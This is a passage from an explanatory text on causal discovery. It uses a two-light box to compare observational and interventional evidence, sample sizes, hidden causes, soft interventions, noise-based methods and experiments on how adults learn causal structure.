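If the lights have no link, learning is much slower. The probability of the wrong hypotheses shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of readings, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many readings. A very weak influence would produce almost the same readings as no influence, so a learner who doesn't know the strength of the link can't quickly rule out a weak one.

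### How many forced readings to plan for

A rate of shrinkage doesn't tell an experimenter how many trials to plan. Until recently, theory offered little help because most work on choosing interventions assumed unlimited data from each one, as Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2024) point out in *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions*. That assumption is unrealistic in genetics, for example, where observing gene activity has become cheap but changing a particular gene accurately is still difficult.

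Castelletti and Consonni worked out sample sizes for their test of an arrow's direction. In their example, the variables are Gaussian, the effect is half the cause plus noise, and 50 undisturbed readings are available for planning. If the two directions are equally likely, an 80% chance of evidence that favours the true direction by a factor of at least 3 takes about 50 forced readings. A factor of 6 takes about 150, and a factor of 10 about 300. They assume that interventions fix their target completely and that no hidden variable affects both variables.

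These numbers are large compared with Ortega's box, where about 34 trials give 100 to 1. The difference comes almost entirely from cases where the forced variable is the effect. Fifty forced readings of the cause have an 83% chance of giving a factor above 10, but 50 forced readings of the effect can never give one. According to their formula, n forced readings can favour the forced variable as the effect by a factor of at most about √(2n/π), even if the readings show no correlation. That limit is 5.6 for 50 readings and only 25 for 1,000.

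If green were forced on in 50 trials of Ortega's box and red was on in 25 of them, the results would favour "red causes green" by about 1,300 to 1. Ortega fixes the matching rate at 3/4, so if green causes red, its influence must be strong, and the trials contradict that. In Castelletti and Consonni's test, the strength of the influence is unknown, and the undisturbed readings are used only for planning, not for calculating the evidence. The forced variable could therefore still be the cause if its influence were very weak, so evidence against that hypothesis grows slowly. Lungu and colleagues found an exponential rate for mixed data, which suggests that using both kinds of reading in the calculation could avoid this slow growth.

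Both of these results depend on the variables being Gaussian. In *Sample Complexity of Distinguishing Cause from Effect*, Acharya, Bhadane and colleagues (2023) allow any distribution over k values and include a hidden common cause as a third hypothesis. The method must pick the right hypothesis with probability at least 2/3. They assume that the two variables depart from independence by more than ε, measured by how much, on average, learning the value of one variable changes the probabilities of the other. For Ortega's lights, this departure is 1/4.

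Their theorems show how undisturbed readings reduce the number of forced readings a learner needs. Without any undisturbed readings, the learner can compare the results of forcing a variable to different values, and the number of forced readings it needs grows as the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε². With undisturbed readings, it can compare the forced results with the usual behaviour of the other variable. About k²/ε² undisturbed readings, up to logarithmic factors, let the learner estimate the usual probabilities well enough to pick one informative value, force it, and decide between two known predictions. This takes on the order of 1/ε² forced readings, regardless of k, and no amount of observation can bring that number much lower.

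If the variables have 10,000 possible values, ε is 1/4, and we ignore the constants that the theorems leave open, an experimenter with no observations needs on the order of 3,000 forced readings. With 10,000 observations, the number falls to about 1,600. Reducing it to 16 would take more than a billion observations. Between those two amounts of observations, the best method that Acharya and colleagues have still uses about 1,600 forced readings, but they haven't proved that no method can use fewer.

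For continuous variables, k is infinite, and no finite number of readings can tell arbitrary distributions apart. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions*, avoid this problem by assuming that the probability densities are smooth and never come too close to zero. They also allow for a hidden common cause, and each of their variables can consist of d measurements. The number of readings needed grows as (1/ε)^τ, where ε is now a lower limit on the relative entropy between the joint distribution and an independent one, and τ is the larger of 2 and 1 + d/(2β). The number β measures how smooth the densities are.

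For densities that are smooth enough, τ is 2, and halving ε takes four times as many readings. But with ten measurements per variable and a β of 1, τ is 6, and halving ε takes 64 times as many. The number of readings needed grows at the same rate whether the learner combines undisturbed and forced readings or uses only forced ones.

Both methods identify a common cause by elimination. If forcing green doesn't change red, and forcing red doesn't change green, but the undisturbed lights are correlated, then something else must influence both. The guarantees cover only systems with exactly one of the three structures, so they don't cover a box where green influences red and a hidden timer also influences both lights.

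## Interventions that cannot separate the hypotheses, and observations that can

Forced trials have separated the two hypotheses so far because the switch set only the intended bulb and one of the hypotheses was true. In a real box, both hypotheses may be false because something else links the lights, and the switch may fail to set the intended bulb or may reach the wrong one. Readings taken without using the switch can sometimes give evidence about causal direction, if the learner assumes more about the box.

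### A hidden timer behind both lights

A hidden timer could also control both lights. Suppose it is up or down with equal probability, and each light independently copies it, on for up and off for down, with probability 0.854. Each light is on half the time, and the two match with probability 0.854² + 0.146², or 3/4. This common-cause hypothesis fits the undisturbed readings exactly as well as the two that Ortega considered.

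If the timer drives both lights, holding green on disconnects green from the timer but doesn't affect red, which is still on half the time. Red is also on half the time if red causes green, so holding green on can't separate these two hypotheses. The table gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/3 and follows two trials. Someone first forces green on and sees red come on, then forces red on and sees green come on.

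| Hypothesis | Probability of red after do(green on) | Posterior after the trial on green | Posterior after the trial on red as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green causes red | 3/4 | 3/7 | 3/8 |
| Red causes green | 1/2 | 2/7 | 3/8 |
| Timer drives both | 1/2 | 2/7 | 1/4 |

The trial on green still favours "green causes red" over each rival by a factor of 3/2, but there are now two rivals, each with probability 2/7, so its own probability is only 3/7. More trials on green will never separate the two rivals, but forcing red will, because green responds to red under only one of them.

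More trials make the pattern clear. Suppose we force green on in 20 trials and red is on in only 10 of them, which is strong evidence against "green causes red". If we then force red on in 20 trials and green is on in 15, the odds are about 14 to 1 for "red causes green" over the timer. If green is on in only 10, the odds are 18 to 1 for the timer.

Two lights can be correlated partly because a timer controls both and partly because one influences the other. Suppose red is on 50% of the time overall, in 75% of the readings where green happens to be on, and in 60% of the trials where someone forces green on. Green then influences red, but too weakly to explain the whole correlation. If forcing red leaves green at its usual rate, the rest must come from a common cause.

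The lights can be correlated even when nothing links them, if some readings are selectively discarded. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, describe a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Among those cars, a broken starter is more likely when the battery is charged, although neither affects the other. The lights on the box would become correlated in the same way if an assistant threw away two thirds of the readings in which they differ. Two unrelated lights, each on half the time, would match in 3/4 of the remaining readings.

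Intervening doesn't help here if the assistant keeps discarding readings. Whichever light is forced on, the other will be on in 3/4 of the trials in the notebook, which favours "green causes red" when green is forced and "red causes green" when red is forced. Both conclusions are false, because the assistant selects readings after the lights have settled, and forcing a light on doesn't remove the effect of that selection.

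### Forcing both lights, or forcing one unreliably

Using the switches for both lights at once removes both factors from every factorization. Whatever positions the experimenter chooses then have probability 1 under every hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) makes the general point that forcing several variables together loses all information about the causal relations among them.

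A switch that works only some of the time is less wasteful than one that always works. Let s be the probability that turning the switch to "on" holds green on. When the switch fails, the hidden mechanism works as usual, and the experimenter can't tell whether the switch worked.

| Lights | If green causes red | If red causes green |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | s × 3/4 + (1 − s) × 3/8 | s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × 3/8 |
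| Green on, red off | s × 1/4 + (1 − s) × 1/8 | s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × 1/8 |
| Green off, red on | (1 − s) × 1/8 | (1 − s) × 1/8 |
| Both off | (1 − s) × 3/8 | (1 − s) × 3/8 |

Dividing one entry in the top row by the other gives the likelihood ratio when both lights are on:

(3 + 3s) / (3 + s)

This ratio is 3/2 for a switch that always works and 1 for one that never works. At s = 0.5 it is 9/7, so the posterior for "green causes red" is 9/16, or 0.5625, instead of the 0.6 that a perfect switch gives. If green stays off, the switch evidently failed, and the trial gives no evidence about direction.

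A switch that works half the time gives about a third as much expected evidence per trial as a perfect switch, 0.069 bits compared with 0.198. An experimenter who could tell when the switch had worked would get 0.099 bits, so the other 0.030 bits are lost because the experimenter can't tell.

Discarding the trials in which green stayed off and treating the others as clean can be worse than doing nothing. If red causes green, green is more likely to have come on by itself when red was on, so red is on in too many of the remaining trials. At s = 0.2, red is on in two thirds of them. The evidence seems to favour "green causes red" whenever red is on in more than about 63% of trials, so the experimenter becomes more and more confident of the wrong direction. The same happens at any s below about 0.31.

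It is safer to keep every trial and compare red's rate when the switch is set to "on" and when it is left alone, ignoring green. If red causes green, red is on half the time in both cases. If green causes red, setting the switch to "on" raises red's rate from 1/2 to 1/2 + s/4.

### Soft interventions

The unreliable switch is what Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call a parametric or "soft" intervention. A hard intervention completely determines the distribution of its target, whereas a soft one changes that distribution but leaves the target's usual causes with some influence. Assigning people an income at random would be a hard intervention. Giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year would be a soft one, because education and family background would still affect their income.

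Sometimes only a soft intervention is possible. Eberhardt and Scheines cite the philosopher John Campbell's argument that nobody can set one of a person's beliefs independently of that person's other beliefs and experiences. If someone did, we would doubt whether the subject was still the same person.

One advantage of soft interventions is that an experimenter can apply several at once without destroying the arrows between their targets. On the box, each light could have a switch that works half the time, with a separate coin flip setting each switch to "on" or "off". If green causes red, red will be on 12.5 percentage points more often when green's switch is at "on" than at "off", and red's switch will make no difference to how often green is on. If red causes green, the reverse holds. A single experiment can therefore settle the direction, which two perfect switches used together could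 not do. However, the signal is weaker than with a perfect switch on green alone, which would have made a difference of 50 points.

### Three lights or more

With more variables, an experiment usually rules out some causal graphs but leaves others indistinguishable. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, worked out exactly which graphs remain indistinguishable after a given set of hard interventions. Their rule uses a graph's skeleton and its v-structures. The skeleton is the graph's set of links without the arrowheads. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two others with no link between them.

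Two graphs fit the same undisturbed distributions exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. A set of experiments also cannot distinguish two such graphs if, for each experiment, deleting the arrows into the forced variables leaves both graphs with the same skeleton. This rule assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the visible ones, and that each variable is left unforced in at least one experiment. Observing the undisturbed system counts as an experiment here.

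Put an amber light between green and red, with links from green to amber and from amber to red. Three graphs without a v-structure have this skeleton, so undisturbed readings can't separate them:

| Graph | Links left after forcing green | Links left after forcing amber |
|---|---|---|
| Green → amber → red | Both | Amber–red |
| Green ← amber → red | Amber–red | Both |
| Green ← amber ← red | Amber–red | Green–amber |

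Forcing green separates the top graph from the other two, but not those two from each other. Forcing amber separates all three, so an experimenter who can make only one intervention should force amber.

How many experiments does it take in the worst case? Eberhardt and Scheines give the answers for N variables with no hidden common causes, assuming that influences never cancel exactly and that each experiment has enough data:

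| Kind of intervention | One variable per experiment | Several per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |
| Soft | N − 1 | 1 |

For 16 lights, this means 15 experiments with one switch at a time, 5 with hard switches in combination, or 1 with soft switches. The soft experiment needs more data, because its analysis requires more tests of independence, each of which takes more variables into account. It is also less robust to hidden common causes, because a soft intervention, unlike a hard one, doesn't break the correlations that such a cause produces between the intervention's target and the other variables. Eberhardt and Scheines give a case with three variables, and a hidden common cause for every pair, in which soft interventions on all three can't show whether one of the arrows exists. They conclude that neither kind of intervention is stronger in general.

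### When experiments are not enough

Hidden common causes make hard interventions less powerful too. In Eberhardt's main example, green affects amber and amber affects red. One hidden variable influences both green and red, and another influences both amber and red. The question is whether green also affects red directly.

Eberhardt gives two sets of probabilities, one with the extra arrow and one without, that match when no light is forced and when any single light is forced. They differ only when someone forces green and amber together. With green forced off and amber forced on, red is on 80% of the time without the arrow and 77.75% of the time with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take a couple of thousand such trials.

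He then constructs a case with the extra arrow that no experiment on the three lights can detect. With amber on, turning green on changes red's probability by an amount that depends on the two hidden variables:

| Hidden variables | Change in red's probability |
|---|---|
| Both up | +2.5 points |
| First up, second down | −2.5 points |
| First down, second up | −10 points |
| Both down | +10 points |

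The four combinations are equally probable, so the changes average to zero. Green affects red in every trial but does not change red's overall rate, whichever of the three lights the experimenter forces. The experimenter could detect the arrow from green to red only by also setting the hidden variables.

Eberhardt takes these cases to show that experiments, including randomized trials, can't be a gold standard for causal discovery by themselves, because what they show depends on the experimenter's other assumptions. That follows, but the undetectable case requires an exact balance among the four numbers, and changing any one of them slightly would make the arrow detectable in principle. Eberhardt says it is unclear how common even his less extreme case is, and that such cases may be rare in practice.

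If we also assume that every influence is linear, forcing one variable at a time is enough to separate the hypotheses, even when there are hidden common causes. In the earlier fertiliser example, an extra unit of fertiliser acting only through the leaves would raise the harvest by 2 × 3, or 6. If the harvest rises by 7 in an experiment, the direct effect must be 1.

### A switch that also reaches the red bulb

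The theorems about both hard and soft interventions assume that an intervention directly affects only its target. Eberhardt and Scheines warn that their results don't hold in general for "fat-hand" interventions, which disturb two variables together. A drug with side effects is one example.

On the box, turning the switch to "on" might also send current to the red bulb, overriding its usual mechanism and lighting it in 3/4 of the trials whichever hypothesis is true. The trials then give no evidence about causal direction. A learner who doesn't know about this extra current still compares 3/4 with 1/2, and becomes more confident with every batch of trials that green causes red, even if red causes green.

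Allowing for a leak beforehand limits the damage. Suppose the learner gives a leak a probability of 1/20, whichever way the lights are wired. As trials accumulate with red on in three quarters of them, they rule out only "red causes green, no leak". The remaining hypotheses are "green causes red", with or without a leak, which has a prior of 1/2, and "red causes green, with a leak", which has a prior of 1/40. The odds for "green causes red" therefore approach but never exceed 20 to 1. To go further, the learner has to test the switch itself, for instance with the green bulb removed.

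Mascaro and Castelletti (2023), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions*, infer an intervention's unknown targets along with the causal graph. In their illustration, a city wants cleaner air. Banning cars only sets the amount of traffic. Requiring particulate filters reduces traffic and also changes how much each car pollutes. Limiting traffic according to the air quality at the start of the week adds an arrow from air quality to traffic. Their method allows for all three, but it can't separate hypotheses that fit every experiment equally well. For example, with only two lights, it can't distinguish a switch that acts directly on one light, with green driving red, from a switch that acts directly on both, with red driving green.

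### When watching is enough

Ortega wrote of two lit bulbs that "it is statistically impossible to tell which one caused the other". This is true of his box, but it would not be if the learner had a reason to expect different readings under each hypothesis without intervening. That reason has to come from knowledge of how causes work.

Observations can separate the hypotheses if an outside influence affects just one of the lights. Suppose the green bulb is loose, and passing lorries briefly shake it out of contact. If green causes red, red will be on in only 1/4 of the readings taken while a lorry passes. If red causes green, or a timer drives both, red will be on in half of those readings, as usual. The lorry changes the green light as an experimenter would, which is the principle behind natural experiments.

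The lorry has to meet most of the conditions that Woodward sets for a switch. It mustn't shake the red bulb too, and nothing that affects red may also affect when lorries pass. If the mechanism runs differently at night, when the road is quiet, red's rate will vary with the traffic whatever causes what. But the lorry doesn't have to override the mechanism completely. If it dislodges the bulb only sometimes, it is a soft intervention, and red's rate falls by less. For lights that are only on or off, the size of the effect if green causes red is

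change in red's rate = change in green's rate × [P(red on | green on) − P(red on | green off)]

When the lorry always knocks green out, red's rate changes by −1/2 × 1/2, or −1/4. If lorries affect green and green affects red, neither factor is zero, so red's rate has to change. An experimenter who sees no change in a long enough record can therefore rule out "green causes red".

When the middle variable in a causal chain has more than two states, the first variable can affect the middle one, and the middle one the last, without the first making any difference to the last. *Causal Direction in Causal Bayes Nets* (Stern and Eva, 2025) gives the example of a terrorist who is about to press a button that sets off a bomb, and a dog that may bite her right hand. The bite affects which hand she uses but not whether she presses the button, and the bomb is equally likely to go off whichever hand she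 uses. So the bite affects how she presses the button, and pressing it affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion.

On the box, this would be like a green bulb that can be off, dim or bright. Passing lorries might dim the bulb when it is bright but never put it out, while red depends only on whether green is lit. Red then doesn't change when lorries pass, even though green causes it. Stern and Eva show that exactly the same probabilities can arise with the arrow between the two variables reversed, and that an outside influence on the other variable may not distinguish the two directions either. A change in red when lorries pass is therefore good evidence that green affects red, but no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

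Sometimes the learner doesn't need to know that the third variable comes from outside. Suppose readings of the lorries are correlated with green but not with red, while green and red are correlated with each other. Only a v-structure with both arrows pointing into green fits this pattern, so red must cause green. This inference assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the lack of correlation between the lorries and red isn't an accident of the kind Stern and Eva describe.

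### A box whose settings change

A learner can also use changes whose source is unknown. Suppose green drives red with the usual matching rate of 3/4, and for some reason green comes on half the time on some days and 90% of the time on others.

| | Ordinary days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| P(green on) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| P(red on given green on) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(red on given green off) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
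| P(red on) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| P(green on given red on) | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| P(green on given red off) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The hypothesis that green causes red uses the first three rows, where only one number changed. If red causes green instead, the last three rows apply, and all of those numbers changed on the same days. The readings from any one day fit both hypotheses equally well. But the coordinated change that the second hypothesis requires is unlikely if the process that sets the cause and the process that links it to its effect change independently of each other.

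*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) builds on a theorem by Guo and colleagues that makes this idea exact. The readings are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, but not independent, because readings with the same unknown settings resemble one another. Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that most real data are like this. They trained a neural network only on artificial data of this kind, and it did about as well as other leading methods on real pairs of causes and effects. This supports their model as a description of typical data, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms in any particular data set change independently.

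### Assumptions about noise

If the learner instead assumes that the second light fails to copy the first equally often whether the first is on or off, the readings from the days when green is on 90% of the time are enough to determine the direction. If green causes red, red fails to match green in 25% of cases, whether green is on or off. If red causes green, green must fail to match red in about 4% of cases when red is on and 75% when red is off, which violates the assumption. On an ordinary day, the failure rate is 25% in both states for either direction, so the readings can't separate the hypotheses.

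The usual version for quantities that vary continuously is the additive noise model. It assumes that the effect is some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. A small example shows how this can favour one direction. Green has brightness 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and red has the same brightness plus either 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Whatever green's brightness, red's varies by one step. Now try to predict green from red:

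| Red's brightness | Possible brightness of green |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 3 |

The uncertainty about green is zero at both ends of red's range and one step in the middle. If red caused green, the noise would therefore depend on red, which the model doesn't allow, so the learner concludes that green causes red.

To apply this to data, a program fits a curve in each direction, calculates how far each reading falls from the curve, and chooses the direction in which these errors depend less on the supposed cause. The method fails if the relationship is a straight line and both the cause and the noise are Gaussian. For example, if red is green plus noise, and green and the noise each have variance 1, then green is half of red, plus Gaussian noise that is independent of red and has variance 1/2. Mooij and colleagues give the general formula.

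Noise in real systems may not be added in this way, so they tested the assumption on 100 pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. The original additive-noise method was among the best and identified the right direction for 63% of pairs, plus or minus 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. They assumed that the pairs were unaffected by hidden common causes, selection or feedback, and said that statistically significant conclusions would require more pairs.

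Later methods have done better on the same collection. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, trained a neural network entirely on simulated systems, and it got 78 of 102 pairs (76.5%) right. Some pairs come from the same source, so they aren't independent tests. Giving those pairs less weight lowers the network's accuracy to 68.4%, slightly below the 69.8% of SLOPPY, a method designed for pairs.

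A method's accuracy also depends on whether it can leave pairs undecided. In *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), a significance test left more than 60 of 98 pairs undecided and was correct on roughly 70% of the rest. When no pair could be left undecided, the test's two versions were correct on 54.1% and 66.3% of all pairs.

*One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), a preliminary working paper, re-ran several methods under a single set of rules that required an answer for each pair of variables, and found accuracies from 54.5% to 77.2%. One method had reached its published accuracy of 82.4% by skipping pairs. Stienstra's own method compares how well a standard program can compress the data in each direction. It gave the correct direction for 88.6% of simulated pairs with a direct causal link. On simulated pairs with only a hidden common cause, it still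 gave a direction, and its answers were at chance level.

In *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026) reviewed the field and found that many programs report a causal direction without any measure of its uncertainty. They propose testing the model separately in each direction. If only one direction passes, the data support it. If both pass, the data can't separate them, as when the relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian. If neither passes, the modelling assumption is probably wrong for this pair of variables.

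If a pair resembles those in the collection and the method errs equally often in both directions, an answer from a method that is right 63% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.63/0.37, or 1.7. At 76.5%, the ratio is 3.3. Forcing green on once and seeing red come on has a ratio of 1.5, so a method's answer gives about as much evidence as one to three such trials. But the ratios from independent trials multiply, whereas more readings of the same pair can't correct an assumption that is false for that pair.

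### Priors that favour one direction

The remaining way to break the tie is through the priors on the unknown probabilities. Uniform priors along each arrow produced a factor of 4/3 from two readings earlier, and the posteriors that Lungu and colleagues studied settled at constants for the same reason. For two lights with uniform priors, the factor in favour of "green causes red" approaches a simple limit as the undisturbed readings accumulate:

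[P(red on) × P(red off)] / [P(green on) × P(green off)]

If green is on 90% of the time and red 70%, this ratio is 0.21/0.09, or 7/3. It doesn't depend on the true direction, so a learner with uniform priors will favour green as the cause by 7 to 3 even if red drives green. In general, such a learner will think the light whose on-rate is further from one half is more likely to be the cause.

Whether the factor of 7/3 counts as evidence depends on where the priors came from. A factory might pick the direction of each box by tossing a coin, then draw the three probabilities along the arrow independently and uniformly. Green would then be the cause in 70% of its boxes with these on-rates, and a learner who ignored the factor would be ignoring real information. If the learner chose uniform priors only for convenience, the factor is not evidence about the direction.

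Statisticians disagree about whether to give hypotheses the same score when no data could separate them. Mascaro and Castelletti choose their priors so that such hypotheses always score the same. Hauser and Bühlmann point out that a Bayesian may deliberately give them different priors, and Brogueira and Figueiredo describe how Dhir and colleagues infer causal direction by comparing models with flexible priors on the functions that link cause and effect. This comparison assumes that the priors describe how causes and mechanisms really vary, which we can't test with undisturbed readings of one box.

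An experimenter who can intervene relies much less on the priors. On the box with on-rates of 90% and 70% and a matching rate of 3/4, forcing green off and seeing red stay off favours "green causes red" by a factor of 0.75/0.3, or 2.5. That single trial gives a larger factor than the 7/3 from undisturbed readings, however many are taken.

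## Experiments with adults who observe or intervene

Learning from the box of lights requires working out what each hypothesis predicts if green is forced on, then comparing those predictions with what red does. Psychologists have tested both abilities in adults, usually with invented systems so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Adults are fairly good at predicting the results of an intervention when they know the causal structure. If they don't know the structure, they identify it more often when they can intervene, but they still learn less than the data would allow, and part of their improvement doesn't come from comparing likelihoods.

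### Predicting from a value seen or a value set

Waldmann and Hagmayer's *Seeing Versus Doing* (2005) studied predictions. In its second experiment, 48 students at the University of Göttingen read about three fictitious substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Some read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan, and the others read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Both groups then studied the same list of 20 animals. In 16 of them, the levels of the three substances were all raised or all normal, and in the other four, one substance differed from the other two.

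The students then imagined 20 new animals and estimated how many would have raised xanthan. In two questions, a doctor had examined the animals and found sonin raised or normal. In the other two, the doctor had injected something that raised or lowered sonin.

The list fits both causal stories equally well, so the correct answers to the first two questions are the same for both groups. Each link holds in nine animals out of ten, so an animal with raised sonin has raised xanthan with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or about 16 animals in 20. If the doctor raises sonin, the answer is still 16 when sonin starts the chain, but it falls to 10 when pixin causes both, because sonin then gives no evidence about pixin, which is raised in half the animals. The table shows the average estimates, with the correct answers in parentheses.

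| What happened to sonin | Pixin causes both | Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor found it raised | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Doctor found it normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Doctor raised it | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Doctor lowered it | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

The students had never seen an intervention on these substances, so they couldn't have learned the 9.0 from experience. A student who had only memorized which substances go together would have answered about 16 to both the first and third questions.

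Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that the 6.3 is too low because some students had trouble imagining what happens when a doctor lowers a level that is already normal. Students' answers also varied widely. The standard deviation for the 9.0 was 5.9, and a group in which half the students said 16 and half said 4 would have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, so we can't tell from the averages how many students did the calculation correctly. A first experiment, with 50 students and five substances, gave a similar pattern with somewhat larger errors.

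Ortega, Lee and Stocker (2015), in *Causal reasoning in a prediction task with hidden causes*, measured the beliefs of individuals instead. Five students each placed at least 600 bets on the colour of a ball. At the start of each round, the left box held four white balls and the right box held one white and three red. The computer swapped the boxes with probability 1/4. Then either the computer or the student picked a box, and the computer drew a ball from it. The scoring rule gave the students the best expected result if they bet according to their true beliefs.

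When the computer picked, it always took the box with the red balls. So if the computer picked the left box, the ball was white with probability 1/4. If the student picked the left box without knowing whether the boxes had been swapped, the probability was

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 13/16

The students learned the game with transparent boxes and then played 400 rounds with opaque ones. From the start of the opaque rounds, four of the five clearly distinguished between a left box the computer had picked and one they had picked themselves. Five people are too few to show how common this ability is, but hundreds of bets per person make it unlikely that the four were lucky. Four experiments in Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, also support the idea that people treat their own choices as interventions.

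### Learning a causal chain by watching and by acting

These students already knew the causal structure or had plenty of time to learn it. Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students at Brown University to discover a causal structure. Each student did one task by observing and another by intervening, with a different story for each. In one story, they were engineers testing a rocket. The temperature was high in half the tests. A high temperature made the pressure high 80% of the time, and high pressure launched the rocket 80% of the time. Otherwise the pressure stayed low and the rocket stayed on the ground.

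The students saw the results of 50 tests as observers and ran 50 tests themselves as interveners, setting either the temperature or the pressure each time. They then chose among five diagrams, so a guess had a 1 in 5 chance of being right.

Most observers chose a diagram in which temperature and pressure are independent causes of the launch, but the test results contradict that diagram. The temperature was low in 25 of the 50 tests and the pressure was high in 20. If the two were independent, about 10 tests should have combined low temperature with high pressure, but none did.

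The same students did better when they intervened, choosing the correct chain more often than any other diagram, though their choices as a group did not differ reliably from random guesses. In the chain, temperature makes no difference to the launch once the pressure is known. Nineteen of the 33 students gave answers consistent with this after intervening, compared with eight after observing.

An ideal learner could have learned much more from the interventions. In one of the five diagrams, pressure caused both the temperature and the launch. That diagram fits the undisturbed tests only if high pressure always produces high temperature. In the true chain, forcing the pressure high leaves the temperature low half the time, so a learner who knew the undisturbed frequencies could expect to rule out the diagram within a couple of tests.

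After intervening, the students also estimated how likely high pressure was when the temperature was low. The correct answer was zero, but their average estimate was close to how often they had seen the two together, including in tests where they had set the pressure high themselves. They may have made the same mistake as the analyst whose notebook had no column for the switch. Lagnado and Sloman point out that the students may instead have taken the question to be about how often the two had occurred together.

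Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, also compared learning by observing with learning by intervening. In their networks, one variable caused two others, two variables caused a third, or three variables formed a chain. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer's summary, people showed some ability to identify the right network by observing and did somewhat better when they could intervene, but remained far from ideal. The interventions people chose generally agreed with those of a Bayesian model that selects the intervention expected to reduce uncertainty most.

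### Time order as a rival explanation

In the rocket task, observers saw the temperature and the pressure together, then clicked a button to see whether the rocket had launched. Interveners set one variable first, then saw the other variable and the launch. This difference in order may have encouraged observers to think of temperature and pressure as separate causes of the launch, and interveners to think of the variable they had set as the cause of both the other variable and the launch.

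*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four experiments, again with a causal chain. In the first, interveners chose the correct model more often than observers. The second and third ruled out explanations based on interveners seeing more useful data, which they can do by creating combinations of values that rarely occur by themselves. The fourth supported the idea that people rely on time order, treating any change that follows their action as a result of it.

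People who do better when they intervene may therefore not be comparing likelihoods the way Ortega's learner does. That learner could work from a written record of the trials, but someone who relies on time order needs to see what happens right after the action.

Timing can also be good evidence on its own. Suppose that the red light comes on by itself about once a minute, at unpredictable moments, and that if the green light controls it, red comes on within a second of green 3/4 of the time. Someone turns green on at an arbitrary moment, and red comes on within a second. If green has no influence on red, this has a probability of about 1/60, so the likelihood ratio is about 45. On Ortega's box, where timing plays no part, the ratio was only 3/2.

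Someone who sees the green light come on by itself, followed a second later by the red one, has weaker evidence that green causes red than someone who switches green on, because a hidden timer might be switching on both lights in turn. That explanation is very unlikely when a person switches green on at an arbitrary moment, because the timer would have to switch it on at the same moment.

But the simple rule of treating every change as a result of one's own action fails if the other variable often changes by itself. If someone forces green on in 20 trials on Ortega's box and red is on in 10 of them, a person following the rule would count 10 successes for green, although the result gives odds of about 18 to 1 against green causing red. The rule can also fail if people learn of an effect before they learn of its cause.

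Lagnado, Waldmann and colleagues (2007) argue in *Beyond covariation* that people first guess a causal structure from time order, interventions and what they already know, then use statistics to check the guess and perhaps to estimate how strong the causes are.

### One's own interventions and other people's

Time order doesn't explain every advantage of acting. In another experiment, 34 students tried to work out how four coloured lights were wired together. Any light could be wired to switch on any other, each connection worked 80% of the time, and no light came on by itself. Half the students turned lights on with buttons, at least 25 times for each wiring. They could also put a bucket over a light to take it out of the circuit. Each of the others watched an animated scientist make the same moves as a student in the first group, with the same results in the same order.

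For each of four wirings, the students then answered 12 yes-or-no questions about which light switched on which. Guessing would give an average of 6 correct answers. Students who had chosen their own tests averaged 11.2 and got every answer right for 54% of the wirings, compared with 9.5 and 29% for those who had watched.

Both groups had the same evidence, so every likelihood ratio was the same and an ideal learner would have done equally well in either group. The watchers also knew which button the scientist was about to press, so they had the same information about time order.

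To test whether the physical act of pressing a button helps people learn, the experimenters had another 48 students press the buttons, but told half of them which button to press, following choices that other students had made. Those who chose for themselves got every answer right for 49% of the wirings, compared with 20% for those who followed instructions. Lagnado and Sloman had found no such difference in 2004, but their task was harder and both groups got fewer than 20% of the answers right, so the two groups could not have differed by much.

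A student who chooses a test probably has a question in mind that the result answers. Someone who sees the same test without that question may not notice why the result matters. Students who chose their own tests tended to give more accurate answers when they ran more of the crucial ones, though the pattern was stronger for some wirings than for others. The experimenters found no such pattern among students who watched or followed instructions.

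In a third experiment, 24 students watched sets of 40 tests that the experimenters had planned. In one version, the tests came in a sensible order, with each light tested by itself first, followed by the bucket tests needed to settle the remaining questions. In the other, the same tests came in random order. Students got every answer right for 85% of the wirings with the sensible order and 60% with the random one. The sensible order may have made the purpose of each test clearer, but it also put similar tests next to each other, which makes them easier to remember.

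### Choosing what to turn on

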